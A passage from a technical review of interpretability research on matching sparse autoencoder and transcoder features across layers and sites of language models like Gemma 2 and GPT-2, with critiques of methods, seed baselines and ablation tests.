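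The effect of folding is easiest to see when all the cosines are equal. Suppose two features at layer A have thresholds 2 and 10, two at layer B have thresholds 3 and 12, and every cosine between the layers is 0.9. Without folding, both pairings score the same. With folding, pairing weak with weak and strong with strong scores 0.9 × (2 × 3 + 10 × 12) = 113.4, while the other pairing scores 0.9 × (2 × 12 + 10 × 3) = 48.6. Strong features also contribute more to the total, so weak ones are more likely to be matched with whatever features remain.

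Balagansky and colleagues report that folding reduced the error between matched weights. This is weak evidence, because they measured the error on folded weights, which is close to the quantity that folded matching minimises. Two tests that don't use the weights provide better evidence. Folding made matched features more likely to be active together. It also improved the results when GPT-4o mini compared the features' descriptions from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features, and judged whether each pair had the same meaning, possibly the same meaning, or different meanings.

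Before layer 10 almost no pairs received the label "same". The share rose in later layers. Balagansky and colleagues mainly blame unequal sparsity in the dictionaries they used, which had these L0 values:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 to 9 | 10 to 24 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 102 | 108 | 141 | 59 | 125 | 68 to 73 | 70 to 83 | 116 |

L0, the average number of features active on a token, falls from 141 at layer 2 to 59 at layer 3. Under one-to-one matching, about 82 of the features active on an average token at layer 2 therefore can't have an active partner at layer 3, even if the network changes nothing between the two layers. When Balagansky and colleagues chose dictionaries with more even L0, the matched features predicted the next layer's activations better in a test that skips a layer.

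But unequal sparsity can hardly be the whole explanation, because L0 is almost constant from layer 5 to layer 9, and "same" labels were still rare there. Balagansky and colleagues also suggest that features in early layers respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe. If so, the judge may be rejecting good matches because the descriptions are poor. Matched features were also active together less often in the early layers, but the rate didn't fall to zero.

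To see how long features last, Balagansky and colleagues matched layers 10, 12 and 20 with every later layer and averaged the judge's labels, which ran from 1 (different) to 3 (same). Similarity declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers. They also tried linking distant layers through a chain of matches between neighbours. This worked about as well as direct matching over short distances but got worse over longer ones. Errors accumulate along such a chain, so if 90% of the matches at each step are right, only about 59% of five-step chains are right throughout. One-to-one matching also assigns a partner at the next layer to a feature that the network has erased, so chains never end.

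### Correlating activations in GPT-2 small

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared activations instead of weights. An early trial of cosine similarities between decoder vectors had given unpromising results, and they suspected that the residual stream might represent the same meaning with a different direction a few layers later. They ran 10 million tokens of text through GPT-2 small, using existing dictionaries for its 12 layers with 24,576 features each, and computed the correlation for every pair of features in neighbouring layers, about six billion pairs.

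Balcells and colleagues count a feature as passing through if it correlates at 0.95 or more with some feature at the next layer, and as disappearing if it doesn't. They count a feature as appearing if no feature at the previous layer correlates with it that strongly. By this test, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, rising to 80% in the later layers. They followed one feature, for panic and fear, from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99 at every step.

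An experimenter set the threshold of 0.95 by hand. They read the descriptions of paired features, judged whether each pair had equivalent meanings, and adjusted the threshold until it separated equivalent pairs from merely similar ones. Some of the excluded pairs are closely related. For example, a layer 8 feature for long number sequences and a layer 9 feature for phone numbers have a correlation of 0.82. If neither has a better match, the test counts the first as disappearing and the second as appearing, although it is more likely that a general feature became more specific.

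Using ten times as much text changed the average correlation by only 0.00019, but nearly all of the six billion correlations are close to zero, so the average is weak evidence about the few that determine whether a feature passes through. Between layers 4 and 5, 86% of the pairs were active together on ten tokens or fewer in the main sample, so their correlations could easily be accidental.

A feature might also seem to disappear because the next dictionary failed to learn it. Balcells and colleagues checked for this by looking at the next dictionary's reconstruction error. Let $x$ be the residual stream at the next layer, $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction and $d$ the decoder direction of the feature that seems to have gone. The amount of $x$ along $d$ splits into two parts:

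$$d \cdot x = d \cdot \hat{x} + d \cdot (x - \hat{x}) .$$

If the network still contained the feature but the dictionary had missed it, the second part should grow with the feature's activation at the earlier layer. They found no sign of this and concluded that the missing features probably no longer exist at the next layer, perhaps because they split or merged.

The check rules out features hidden in the error, but it can't show that the direction has left the residual stream. If the next dictionary represents the direction through a combination of other features, the reconstruction includes it and leaves nothing in the error. The check also covered only features whose possible successors were all often active when the feature was not. The main result instead counted a feature as disappearing if its best correlation was below 0.95, so a feature with a best correlation of 0.9 would count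 as disappearing but might never be checked.

Some of the new features look like combinations of old ones. Balcells and colleagues found a layer 2 feature for mentions of Estonia that was almost never active unless two layer 1 features were active too, one for places in the Baltic region and the other for place names, particularly in Estonia. They compare this to a logical AND. Another layer 2 feature was active on the word "evidence" in several contexts, and a related layer 4 feature was specific to evidence in court. Any one-to-one matching rule misses such relationships. However, correlation alone can't show that the earlier features cause the later one, and ablations supported a causal link for only some correlated pairs.

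### Why the two studies seem to disagree

One study found features that last for about five layers, while the other found that most features disappear at the next layer. Their results on depth also differ, with matches becoming more common in the later layers of Gemma 2 and less common in those of GPT-2.

Much of the disagreement over persistence comes from how each study measured it. Balagansky and colleagues report average scores, while Balcells and colleagues count the features that clear a high threshold. Suppose the judge labels 30% of pairs the same (3 points), 50% possibly the same (2 points) and 20% different (1 point). The average is 2.1 out of 3, which suggests considerable similarity, but fewer than a third of the pairs might pass a test for near-identical features. The two networks also differ in depth, so their layer counts are not directly comparable. Five layers are about a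 fifth of the depth of Gemma 2 2B, which is equivalent to a little over two layers of GPT-2 small.

The descriptions probably explain part of the difference in early layers. In one example from Balcells and colleagues, GPT-3.5 described a layer 0 feature as being about padding or cushioning, but the feature was active on the words "pad" and "pads". It correlated at 0.99 with a layer 1 feature described as being about objects with flat surfaces. A judge who saw only the descriptions would probably call these features different. GPT-4o, a better model, wrote the descriptions for Gemma 2, but they could have the same problem.

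In the later study *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) applied several methods to both networks with the same judge. They represent a feature by the tokens on which it is most active, weighted by how active it is, and describe each token by the network's internal vector at one chosen layer. They use optimal transport to measure the distance between two features, which is the least effort needed to turn one weighted set of vectors into the other. Two features can therefore match if their top tokens are different but have similar vectors.

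For comparison they also matched features by decoder cosine and by SAE Match's distance between decoder weights. A language model then judged descriptions of the matched pairs, and these are the shares it called similar:

| Network and site | Layers | Optimal transport | Cosine | SAE Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, residual stream | 5 and 6 | 68% | 66% | 56% |
| GPT-2, residual stream | 5 and 11 | 23% | 20% | 22% |
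| GPT-2, residual stream | 0 and 11 | 17% | 12% | 10% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 12 and 13 | 59% | 20% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 12 and 25 | 34% | 10% | 7% |

In the middle of GPT-2, most features have a counterpart one layer later if a similar description counts as a match, but more than half of the features at every layer failed Balcells and colleagues' stricter test. The two studies also used different dictionaries, so the stricter test may not explain the whole gap. Over six layers, the share of features with a counterpart falls to less than a quarter by every method.

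The differences between methods on the residual stream are mostly too small to interpret, because each percentage is based on 100 sampled pairs and sampling error alone can move it by several points. The gap is much larger on MLP outputs, plausibly because they don't carry earlier directions forward as the residual stream does, so two MLPs can respond to similar text and write in unrelated directions. But the test favours optimal transport, because both the method and the descriptions depend on a feature's most active tokens.

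### How much do random seeds agree?

Neither of the 2024 studies compared its results with a baseline of two dictionaries trained at the same layer from different random starts. Paulo and Belrose measured that baseline three months later. In Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features attached to an MLP, only 30% of the features in one dictionary had a match in the other. The figure was 42% in Pythia-160M, a much smaller network, with dictionaries of 32,768 features. The two Pythia dictionaries were trained on the same data in the same order.

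Adding more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Many of these still had clear descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its nearest counterpart in another dictionary pointed in an almost unrelated direction. So a feature with a clear description may not appear again when someone retrains the dictionary.

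This makes the large turnover between layers much harder to interpret. More than half of GPT-2's features have no match at the next layer, but that would be unremarkable if half also had no match in a second dictionary at the same layer. Paulo and Belrose's figures of 30% and 42% can't serve as the missing same-layer baseline, because they come from other networks, another site and a different matching rule.

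A shared random seed may also have inflated the agreement between layers in SAE Match. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, and they think SAE Match's positive results probably depend on this. Dictionaries at neighbouring layers that start from identical directions and train on similar activations may settle on similar features, even where independent starts would have led to different ones. Agreement between layers could then be higher than agreement between two independently seeded dictionaries at one layer.

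Two results suggest that the shared seed can't fully explain the matches. When Balagansky and colleagues compared features with the same index at neighbouring layers, instead of searching for the best match, the weights differed greatly, so the features had not simply stayed close to a common starting point. Cao and colleagues also used Gemma Scope dictionaries, for the MLP outputs of Gemma 2, but matching by weights found close matches for only about a fifth of the features. Repeating SAE Match on dictionaries with independent seeds would test this directly.

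### Which features reappear

Gerasimov and colleagues, including two of the three SAE Match researchers, later measured how consistently individual features reappear across training seeds. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. Many features reappeared in nearly every dictionary, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

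They call a feature stable if it reappears at least 95% of the time and unstable if it reappears at most 5% of the time. In their comparison of dictionary types at layer 7, all with the same width, the choice of type and sparsity made a considerable difference:

| Type | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on activations | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
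| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 11.8% |

The ReLU dictionaries were the most stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately. For TopK, the stable share fell as L0 rose. Uneven sparsity across layers, like that in the early layers of the SAE Match experiment, can therefore change the within-layer baseline as well as the matches between layers. A stricter cosine threshold lowered the stable share for every dictionary type but did not change their order of stability.

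The baseline also varies with depth. With TopK dictionaries of the same width, the unstable share in GPT-2 fell from 22% at layer 4 to 8% at layer 7 and 3% at layer 10. In Gemma 2 2B it fell from about 4% at layer 7 to 0.5% at layer 18. Matches between later layers might therefore become more common because the dictionaries there are more reproducible, which could explain part of the trend in Gemma 2. Balcells and colleagues saw the opposite trend in GPT-2, with greater turnover in later layers. If their dictionaries also became more reproducible with depth, that turnover is more likely to reflect real changes in the network, or a correlation test that is harder for later features to pass.

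Gerasimov and colleagues also came close to a fair comparison between layers. They trained 21 dictionaries at each layer of GPT-2, sorted the features by stability, and looked for matches at the next layer with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Stable features were much more likely than unstable ones to have a match. This is partly expected, because a feature that rarely reappears at its own layer has little chance of reappearing at the next. Still, it means that many failed matches between layers are due more to the dictionaries' random initialization than to the network. Stable features with no match are therefore the first place to look for what a layer changes.

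Unstable features may not matter much. They tend to be rare and to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing them harmed the reconstruction and the network's predictions much less than removing stable features, even when they removed four times as many unstable ones. Counting every feature equally can therefore understate how much of the important content two dictionaries share.

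The unstable features rarely reappear individually, but together they occupy much the same subspace in every dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues built a small artificial case with 32 dimensions, in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Dictionaries trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time because each dictionary divided the plane differently. Dictionaries trained on two different layers could likewise contain the same plane but have few matching features within it. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this mechanism may not explain every unstable feature in a real network.

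Even a close match in weights doesn't guarantee that two features do the same thing. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, found that in image networks, removing a feature had nearly the same effect as removing its match for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the setting. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) proposes a method that avoids matching separate dictionaries. It works backwards from the network's output, training the features at each layer to predict those at the next. Because this training links the layers' features, agreement between them is no longer independent evidence that the network itself carries a feature forward.

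## Comparing dictionaries at different sites within one layer

The residual stream after a layer is the sum of the previous residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output, $r_l = r_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$, so a dictionary trained on it should share features with dictionaries trained on each of the three. The attention and MLP dictionaries may share few features, since each should contain only what its own block writes.

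This assumes that the residual-stream dictionary has room for every feature, but it may not. Suppose the MLP output is a tenth as long as the residual stream. If the dictionary left it out, only about 1% of the residual stream's squared length would go unreconstructed, so training may favour larger features that earlier layers wrote. A feature can then be missing from the residual-stream dictionary even though the MLP writes it regularly.

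Lieberum and colleagues compared three sites in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B without matching features, by measuring how reconstruction error changes with a token's position in the text. At all three sites, the error starts near zero and rises quickly over the first few tokens. For attention outputs, it levels off after about 100 tokens. For MLP outputs, it peaks at around the tenth token and declines slightly, and for the residual stream it levels off more gradually. The researchers speculate that attention is most useful when there is a lot of earlier text to draw on, while MLPs do more local work, such as recognising short phrases.

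### Tracing a residual-stream feature to its source

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, tried to find out where each residual-stream feature in Gemma 2 2B comes from. They used Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 features each. For a feature with decoder direction $f$ in the dictionary on $r_l$, they computed its cosine similarity with every decoder direction at three earlier points and kept the highest at each:

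$$s_P = \max_k \; f \cdot d_k^{(P)}, \qquad P \in \{\text{previous residual stream},\ \text{MLP output},\ \text{attention output}\}.$$

This is nearest-neighbour matching, which uses only the weights. It runs backwards from the later site because matching forwards would show where old features go but would be less useful for finding new ones. The three scores give four patterns:

| Previous residual stream | MLP or attention output | Interpretation | Another possible cause |
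|---|---|---|---|
| high | low | carried over from the previous layer | the MLP or attention dictionary missed the feature |
| high | high | processed by the block | the block only made the feature stronger |
| low | high | newly created | the previous residual-stream dictionary missed the feature |
| low | low | unexplained | the feature combines several earlier ones |

What counts as a high or low cosine varies by layer. If 16,000 directions were random in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the highest cosine with any given direction would be about 0.08. Real features are less evenly spread, so accidental similarities are probably higher.

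Laptev and colleagues describe a layer 7 feature in a chain of features about particle physics. Its similarity is 0.82 with an MLP feature about datasets and measurements, but only 0.3 with the closest feature in the previous residual stream, which is about dark matter. They call the layer 7 feature processed because they think the MLP added something to an existing theme, but with a similarity of only 0.3, it could equally count as newly created. A layer 17 feature in the same chain is a clearer case of processing, with similarities of 0.79 with the MLP feature and 0.48 with the feature in the previous residual stream. If the directions of those two features are perpendicular, they account for $0.79^2 + 0.48^2$, or about 85%, of the layer 17 feature's squared length.

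The method can't detect erasure. An MLP removes a direction by writing its negative, which has a cosine of −1 with the original, and the search keeps only the highest cosine. The search also starts from the later dictionary, which doesn't contain the erased feature.

Labels such as "newly created" are claims about computation, and similar weights are only indirect evidence for them. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale from presence in the activations to an explanation of the computation, and require an intervention for claims near the top. Laptev and colleagues first checked whether matched features are active together, then tested the matches by deactivating features.

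### Does similarity predict joint activation?

For this check, Laptev and colleagues drew 250 samples each from web text, short synthetic stories, mathematical text and Python code, and took five random tokens from each sample. For every active residual-stream feature, they looked at its closest match at each of the three earlier points and recorded which of these predecessors were active on the same token. Seven combinations have at least one active predecessor. Features with none went into an eighth group, "From nowhere".

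The scores generally agreed with the activations. Features whose only active predecessor was in the MLP tended to have a high MLP score and a low residual score. Laptev and colleagues conclude that similarity is a good proxy for joint activation.

One set of statistical tests compared features that had an active predecessor only in the MLP with features that had active predecessors in both the MLP and attention. The attention scores should differ between these groups, and they did in every test. The MLP and residual scores ideally would not differ, since the MLP predecessor is active in both groups and the residual predecessor in neither, but the MLP scores differed in 72% of tests and the residual scores in 67%. With 1,250 tokens per collection and probably dozens of active features on each token, even small differences can be statistically significant. The tests therefore show a relationship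 across many features, but they don't show how reliably a high score predicts joint activation for any one feature.

"From nowhere" was the largest of the eight groups. Laptev and colleagues suggest that this is because some features are active only sporadically, or because the matching made mistakes. One likely source of mistakes is that the matching checked only one candidate at each site. If the earlier dictionary has split a feature into several finer ones, the closest may be inactive while another is active. In a later sample, the researchers counted a predecessor as active if any of the five closest candidates was active. Many more features then had several sources, most often the previous residual stream and the MLP together. But checking five candidates also makes accidental matches more likely.

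A feature's group can also change between tokens. A feature in the attention-only group had a 45% probability of appearing elsewhere with both a residual and an attention predecessor. Saying that attention supplied the feature on a particular token is therefore more accurate than calling it an attention feature.

### Changes with depth

The mix of groups changes considerably over the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. The proportions vary from layer 0 to layer 5, then stay fairly steady from layer 6 to layer 15. Laptev and colleagues attribute the early features with no active predecessor, or only a residual one, to a disorderly early stage of processing. From layer 16, features with only a residual predecessor become more common. Those with only an MLP predecessor increase briefly around layer 18 and then decline. Laptev and colleagues infer that the last layers create fewer new features and mostly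 pass on existing ones.

As with matches between neighbouring layers, part of the later trend could come from the dictionaries, which Gerasimov and colleagues found to be more reproducible at layer 18 than at layer 7. This doesn't explain the brief rise in MLP features around layer 18. Laptev and colleagues had no seed replicates, so they couldn't separate the two causes.

Repeating the analysis with Llama Scope gave a similar division into three parts, with changes after layers 8 and 16 of the 32-layer network. This makes it less likely that the pattern comes from one particular set of dictionaries, although the boundaries are approximate.

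### Why attention dictionaries are hard to compare

Laptev and colleagues could not use Gemma Scope's attention dictionaries because a cosine requires two vectors with the same number of entries. Those dictionaries are attached before the output projection (the linear map into the residual stream), where the vector has 2,048 entries instead of the residual stream's 2,304. Laptev and colleagues therefore trained a new SAE for every layer on the attention output just before the network adds it to the residual stream.

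It should also be possible to convert the existing directions. Let $W_O$ be the output projection. In Gemma 2 a normalisation step follows, which divides the whole vector by a single number and then multiplies each entry by a learned scale. If $g$ is the vector of those scales, an attention feature with decoder direction $d$ adds to the residual stream along

$$g \odot (W_O\, d),$$

where $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The other features active on the token affect the size of this contribution, but not its direction.

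A converted dictionary might differ from one trained after the projection. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained theirs before the projection and expected the same features after it, because the projection is linear. That is reasonable if the dictionary can represent everything. But if the projection shrinks a direction to a tenth of its length, the squared error along that direction falls to a hundredth. A dictionary trained after the projection, with too few features to represent everything, might then use them for other directions. Kissane and colleagues had a good reason to train before the projection, because each part of a decoder direction there belongs to a known attention head, which shows how strongly each head writes the feature.

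In Gemma 2, Laptev and colleagues found few features with an active attention predecessor. With Llama Scope, they instead found a "clear prevalence of attention features", and they suspect that they had not trained their own attention SAEs for Gemma 2 well enough. Initialization may also have contributed. Gemma Scope's dictionaries share a random seed, which could make its residual and MLP features more alike, and the new attention dictionaries may not have used that seed. The scarcity of attention features in Gemma 2 is therefore weak evidence about the network itself.

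### Features found at only one site

Kissane and colleagues had already proposed in June 2024 that some features are unique to attention. They trained dictionaries on the attention outputs of several networks, including every layer of GPT-2 small, and repeatedly found three families of features. One family identifies the immediate context, such as being inside a question, and another identifies the general topic of the text, such as pets. The third is for induction, which means predicting that a sequence from earlier in the text will repeat.

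One induction feature, in a small two-layer network, predicts the word "board". If "black" appears in a text after "blackboard", the feature is active on the later "black", where "board" is likely to come next. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of such features, each for a different predicted token. They knew of no induction features in dictionaries trained on MLPs, so they hypothesised that these features are unique to attention.

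The architecture partly supports this idea. Recognising the repetition requires information from an earlier token, and an MLP processes each token separately. But once attention has written an induction feature, it becomes part of the residual stream. A dictionary trained there could learn it, and so could the encoder of a transcoder, which reads the MLP input. The MLP could also respond by writing a different direction on the same tokens. Judged by activations, an SAE on the MLP output would then have an induction feature, even if none of its decoder directions matched the one attention wrote.

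The lack of known examples is also weak evidence, since a dictionary has thousands of features and researchers look closely at only some of them. A proper search would be fairly simple. Kissane and colleagues checked the "board" feature with a rule that finds the relevant pattern in text. Strong activations nearly always fitted the pattern. In a million tokens, they found 68 places where the pattern was present but the feature was inactive, often because another token was a stronger candidate for repetition. A researcher could use the same rule to search an MLP dictionary for a feature that is active on the same tokens.

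If no feature fits, the next step would be to train a linear classifier to detect the pattern from the MLP output. If the classifier succeeds, the MLP output contains the pattern and the dictionary failed to capture it. If it fails, the MLP output probably doesn't contain the pattern in a linear form, and the feature is missing because of the network, not the dictionary. Retraining the dictionary with different random seeds would also help, because a feature for one predicted word is rare, and rare features often fail to reappear in retrained dictionaries.

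### An SAE and a transcoder on the same MLP

An SAE on an MLP's output and a transcoder for that MLP write to the same site, so comparing them changes the objective but not the site they write to.

The two objectives could lead to different features even if both dictionaries were perfect. Suppose the MLP writes the same direction for two unrelated kinds of input, French text and wine lists. The SAE reads only the MLP's output, so it may learn one feature for both. The transcoder reads the MLP's input, so it may learn two features with the same decoder direction but different encoder directions.

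Paulo and colleagues compared SAEs, plain transcoders and skip transcoders with the same width and number of active features. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each feature from examples. A judge then used the description to predict which tokens activate the feature. They also spliced each dictionary into the network and measured the percentage increase in its prediction loss. In each cell below, the order is SAE, plain transcoder, skip transcoder, with a dash where they did not train a plain transcoder:

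| Network | Active features | Interpretability score (%) | Increase in loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 74.6 / 85.4 / 86.4 | 1.10 / 1.23 / 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 71.8 / 83.7 / 86.9 | 0.79 / 1.46 / 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 78.4 / – / 89.5 | 0.49 / – / 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2 / – / 85.7 | 1.50 / – / 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5 / – / 84.6 | 1.60 / – / 0.53 |

Skip transcoders did better than SAEs on both measures in every network, and Paulo and colleagues recommend them over SAEs trained on MLP outputs. In their other tests, the two types were about equally good at providing features for simple classification tasks and about equally prone to absorption, in which a specific feature such as "lion" fires in place of a general one such as "starts with L".

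Lieberum and colleagues had reported a less favourable result for Gemma Scope, whose transcoders increased the network's loss more than its MLP-output SAEs did. The two results can be reconciled because Gemma Scope used plain transcoders, and in Pythia-160M the plain transcoders of Paulo and colleagues also increased the loss more than the SAEs did. The linear skip connection gave transcoders their advantage.

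The skip connection complicates feature comparisons, though. It handles part of the MLP's behaviour outside the dictionary, so a skip transcoder may have no feature for a direction that an SAE needs one to represent. Paulo and colleagues compared scores rather than matching individual features, so their results don't show how many features the two types share. Matching decoder directions would be a natural way to find out, since both types write to the same space. (A crosscoder that spans the MLP's input and output is another way to relate the two sites.)

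### Transcoder features that follow single neurons

An MLP also has units of its own, and some dictionary features turn out to be close copies of them. Inside the MLP are thousands of neurons, and each adds a fixed direction to the output, multiplied by the neuron's activation. In the gated MLPs of current language models, neuron $i$ has the activation

$$\sigma(w_i^{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_i^{\text{up}} \cdot x),$$

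where $\sigma$ is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Strong activations can be positive or negative. For positive ones, the neuron responds mainly to the input direction $w_i^{\text{up}} + w_i^{\text{gate}}$, and for negative ones to $w_i^{\text{up}} - w_i^{\text{gate}}$. Each sign of a neuron therefore has something like an encoder and a decoder direction.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) defines a neuron feature as a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder both closely match the same neuron. Across 13 open-source transcoders, with a cosine threshold of 0.7, neuron features made up 4% to 31% of the dictionary in the second half of the network. Because they are active much more often than other features, they accounted for 14% to 59% of all feature activations there, and for more than half in seven of the 13 transcoders.

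The researchers also trained transcoders and MLP-output SAEs for the same MLP, at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with two seeds of each. The closest comparison has about 262,000 features and 64 active per token in both types:

| | Transcoder | MLP-output SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Features that reappear with the other seed | about 8% | 4.8% |
| Neuron features, as a share of the dictionary | about 5% | 4.4% |
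| Neuron features, as a share of activations | 19.6% | 19.2% |
| Share of reappearing features that are neuron features | about 62% | 76% |

The figures are similar, but their definitions differ slightly. An SAE takes the MLP output as input and reconstructs it, so the researchers compared both its encoder and decoder directions with the neuron's output direction, using a looser threshold of 0.5.

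The table also provides a baseline for matching SAE features to transcoder features. If fewer than one feature in ten reappears when only the seed changes, a low match rate between an SAE and a transcoder would be weak evidence about their objectives. Weighting features by how often they are active would be more informative, because the features that reappear in the transcoder account for about 20% of its activations.

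Neuron features may not be the only reliable part of a transcoder. The dictionaries in the table use TopK. In a JumpReLU transcoder of the same width, about 67,000 features reappeared with another seed, but only about 13,000 of these were neuron features. The researchers don't explain what the others are.

Their evidence on computation is stronger, at least for JumpReLU dictionaries from Gemma Scope 2. They measured how small changes to the input affect the outputs of the MLP and the transcoder, then took the cosine between the two matrices of effects. At layer 22, the cosine was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for its neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for its other features.

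Other features can still represent things that single neurons don't. The researchers searched the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B for features that detect particular two-word phrases, such as "social security". The selected transcoder feature's strongest example contained the phrase for 76% of the phrases, while the same was true of neurons for almost none. The researchers are unsure whether the network itself represents these phrases as separate features.

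Some of the remaining features may come largely from random initialization. In a TopK transcoder, the encoder directions of features that matched no neuron had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their initial values. Two such dictionaries trained at different sites from the same seed could therefore have matching features partly because training had barely moved those features from their shared starting directions. The risk seems smaller for JumpReLU dictionaries like those in Gemma Scope, because most of the active features in the JumpReLU transcoder had moved far from their starting directions.

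Choosing between neurons and the MLP output is also a choice of site. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that in Gemma 2 2B, circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the entries of the MLP output vector, at similar faithfulness. The neuron circuits were also close to circuits built from SAE features. The output vector has only 2,304 entries, and each mixes contributions from thousands of neurons. An SAE trained there has to undo some of that mixing, which may be why many of its most active features point in the directions that single neurons write.

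## Intervening through matched features

Matching by weights shows that two features have similar directions, and matching by activations shows that they respond to similar text. Neither shows that the network uses them in the same way. For example, a feature for American cities and a feature for words that follow "New" may both be active on the word "York", although neither causes the other.

An intervention removes or strengthens one feature and changes nothing else in the run directly, so any other change must depend on that feature. Researchers have used interventions to test whether a feature can replace its match and whether a later feature depends on an earlier one.

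### Matched features with different effects

The most careful measurements come from dictionaries trained at the same layer with different seeds. Li removed a feature from one layer of an image network, separately removed its match from the second dictionary, and compared the two changes in the network's final output. If $\delta$ is the first change and $\delta'$ the second, the output error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2},$$

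summed over a set of images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half as large as the first change.

As a check, Li made copies of each dictionary in which every feature kept its decoder direction but had another feature's encoder. Each feature and its copy had a decoder cosine similarity of exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed.

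A match therefore has to get both the direction and the activations right. At the layer itself, the error between two features' contributions is

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' activations across tokens, and $r$ is the overall size of the second feature's activations divided by that of the first. If $r$ is 1 and both cosines are 0.9, the error is 0.38, which is too high to pass. With both at 0.95, it is 0.195. At a decoder cosine of 0.7, a common threshold for a match, the error is at least $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$, even if the two features are active on exactly the same tokens. Many pairs that count as matches in the literature would therefore fail this test. Li found that the error at the layer predicted the result at the output for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

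A dictionary feature can also match a known feature with near-perfect cosine similarity and still do nothing. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a test with 22 known features, which the researchers could present one at a time. In a well-trained dictionary, two of the 22 matches had a cosine above 0.9999 but were never active when the known feature was present, and removing them had no effect.

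### Skipping a layer

Balagansky and colleagues tested whether matched features in Gemma 2 2B could replace the computation between two layers. They encoded the residual stream at layer $t$, gave each feature's activation to its match at layer $t+1$, and decoded with the second dictionary:

$$\hat{x}^{(t+1)} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(t+1)}\, P\, f^{(t)} + b_{\text{dec}}^{(t+1)},$$

where $f^{(t)}$ holds the activations at layer $t$ and $P$ reorders them. The network then continued from $\hat{x}^{(t+1)}$, so the layer in between never ran. They measured the rise in prediction loss on 100 samples each of web text, Wikipedia text and code.

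From about layer 10 onwards, skipping a layer in this way had little effect on the loss, except that the loss on code rose at the last layer. Balagansky and colleagues conclude that the matched features have similar meanings. But they also tried a simpler replacement without matching, encoding and decoding the residual stream with the layer $t$ dictionary and passing the result on as if it came from layer $t+1$. Matching did worse than this baseline in the early layers and eventually did as well in the later ones.

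The small loss after layer 10 is therefore weak evidence for the matches. One layer usually changes the residual stream only a little, so the old vector is already a good estimate of the new one. If each feature's match has nearly the same decoder direction, decoding with the second dictionary gives nearly the old vector. A random pairing would presumably do much worse, so the test can detect bad matches. But it would show that matched features capture what the layer does only if matching beat the baseline by predicting some of the change.

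Matching did worse in a closer look at layers 20 and 21, with five levels of sparsity, where it raised the loss more than the baseline did. One-to-one matching pairs even features that have no real counterpart, and these add wrong directions to the reconstruction, whereas the baseline leaves them as they were. Consistent with this explanation, Laptev and colleagues found that between layers 14 and 15, nearest-neighbour matching by cosine similarity reconstructed the next residual stream better than one-to-one matching did.

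Cao and colleagues also replaced features with their matches from another layer, and in their results the prediction loss depended little on the quality of the matches. For the MLP outputs at layers 12 and 13 of Gemma 2 2B, optimal transport had found almost three times as many similar pairs as decoder cosine, but the losses were nearly the same, at 2.74784 for optimal transport and 2.74774 for decoder cosine.

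### Removing a feature and measuring the next layer

A more direct test is to remove an earlier feature and measure the change in a particular later one. Balcells and colleagues used this test in GPT-2 small to find out whether correlated features in neighbouring layers affect each other. They set one feature to zero at layer $k$, added the reconstruction error back so that nothing else changed, and ran the next layer. They measured the effect as the absolute value of the average change in the later feature's activation.

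Testing every pair was impossible, so they sampled pairs at every level of similarity. They divided the scale into ten equal ranges and drew ten pairs from each range for each of the 11 pairs of neighbouring layers, which gives 110 pairs per range. They repeated this for four measures of similarity:

- Pearson correlation;
- Jaccard similarity, which is how often both features are active as a share of the tokens on which at least one is;
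- sufficiency, which is how often the later feature is active when the earlier one is;
- necessity, which is how often the earlier feature is active when the later one is.

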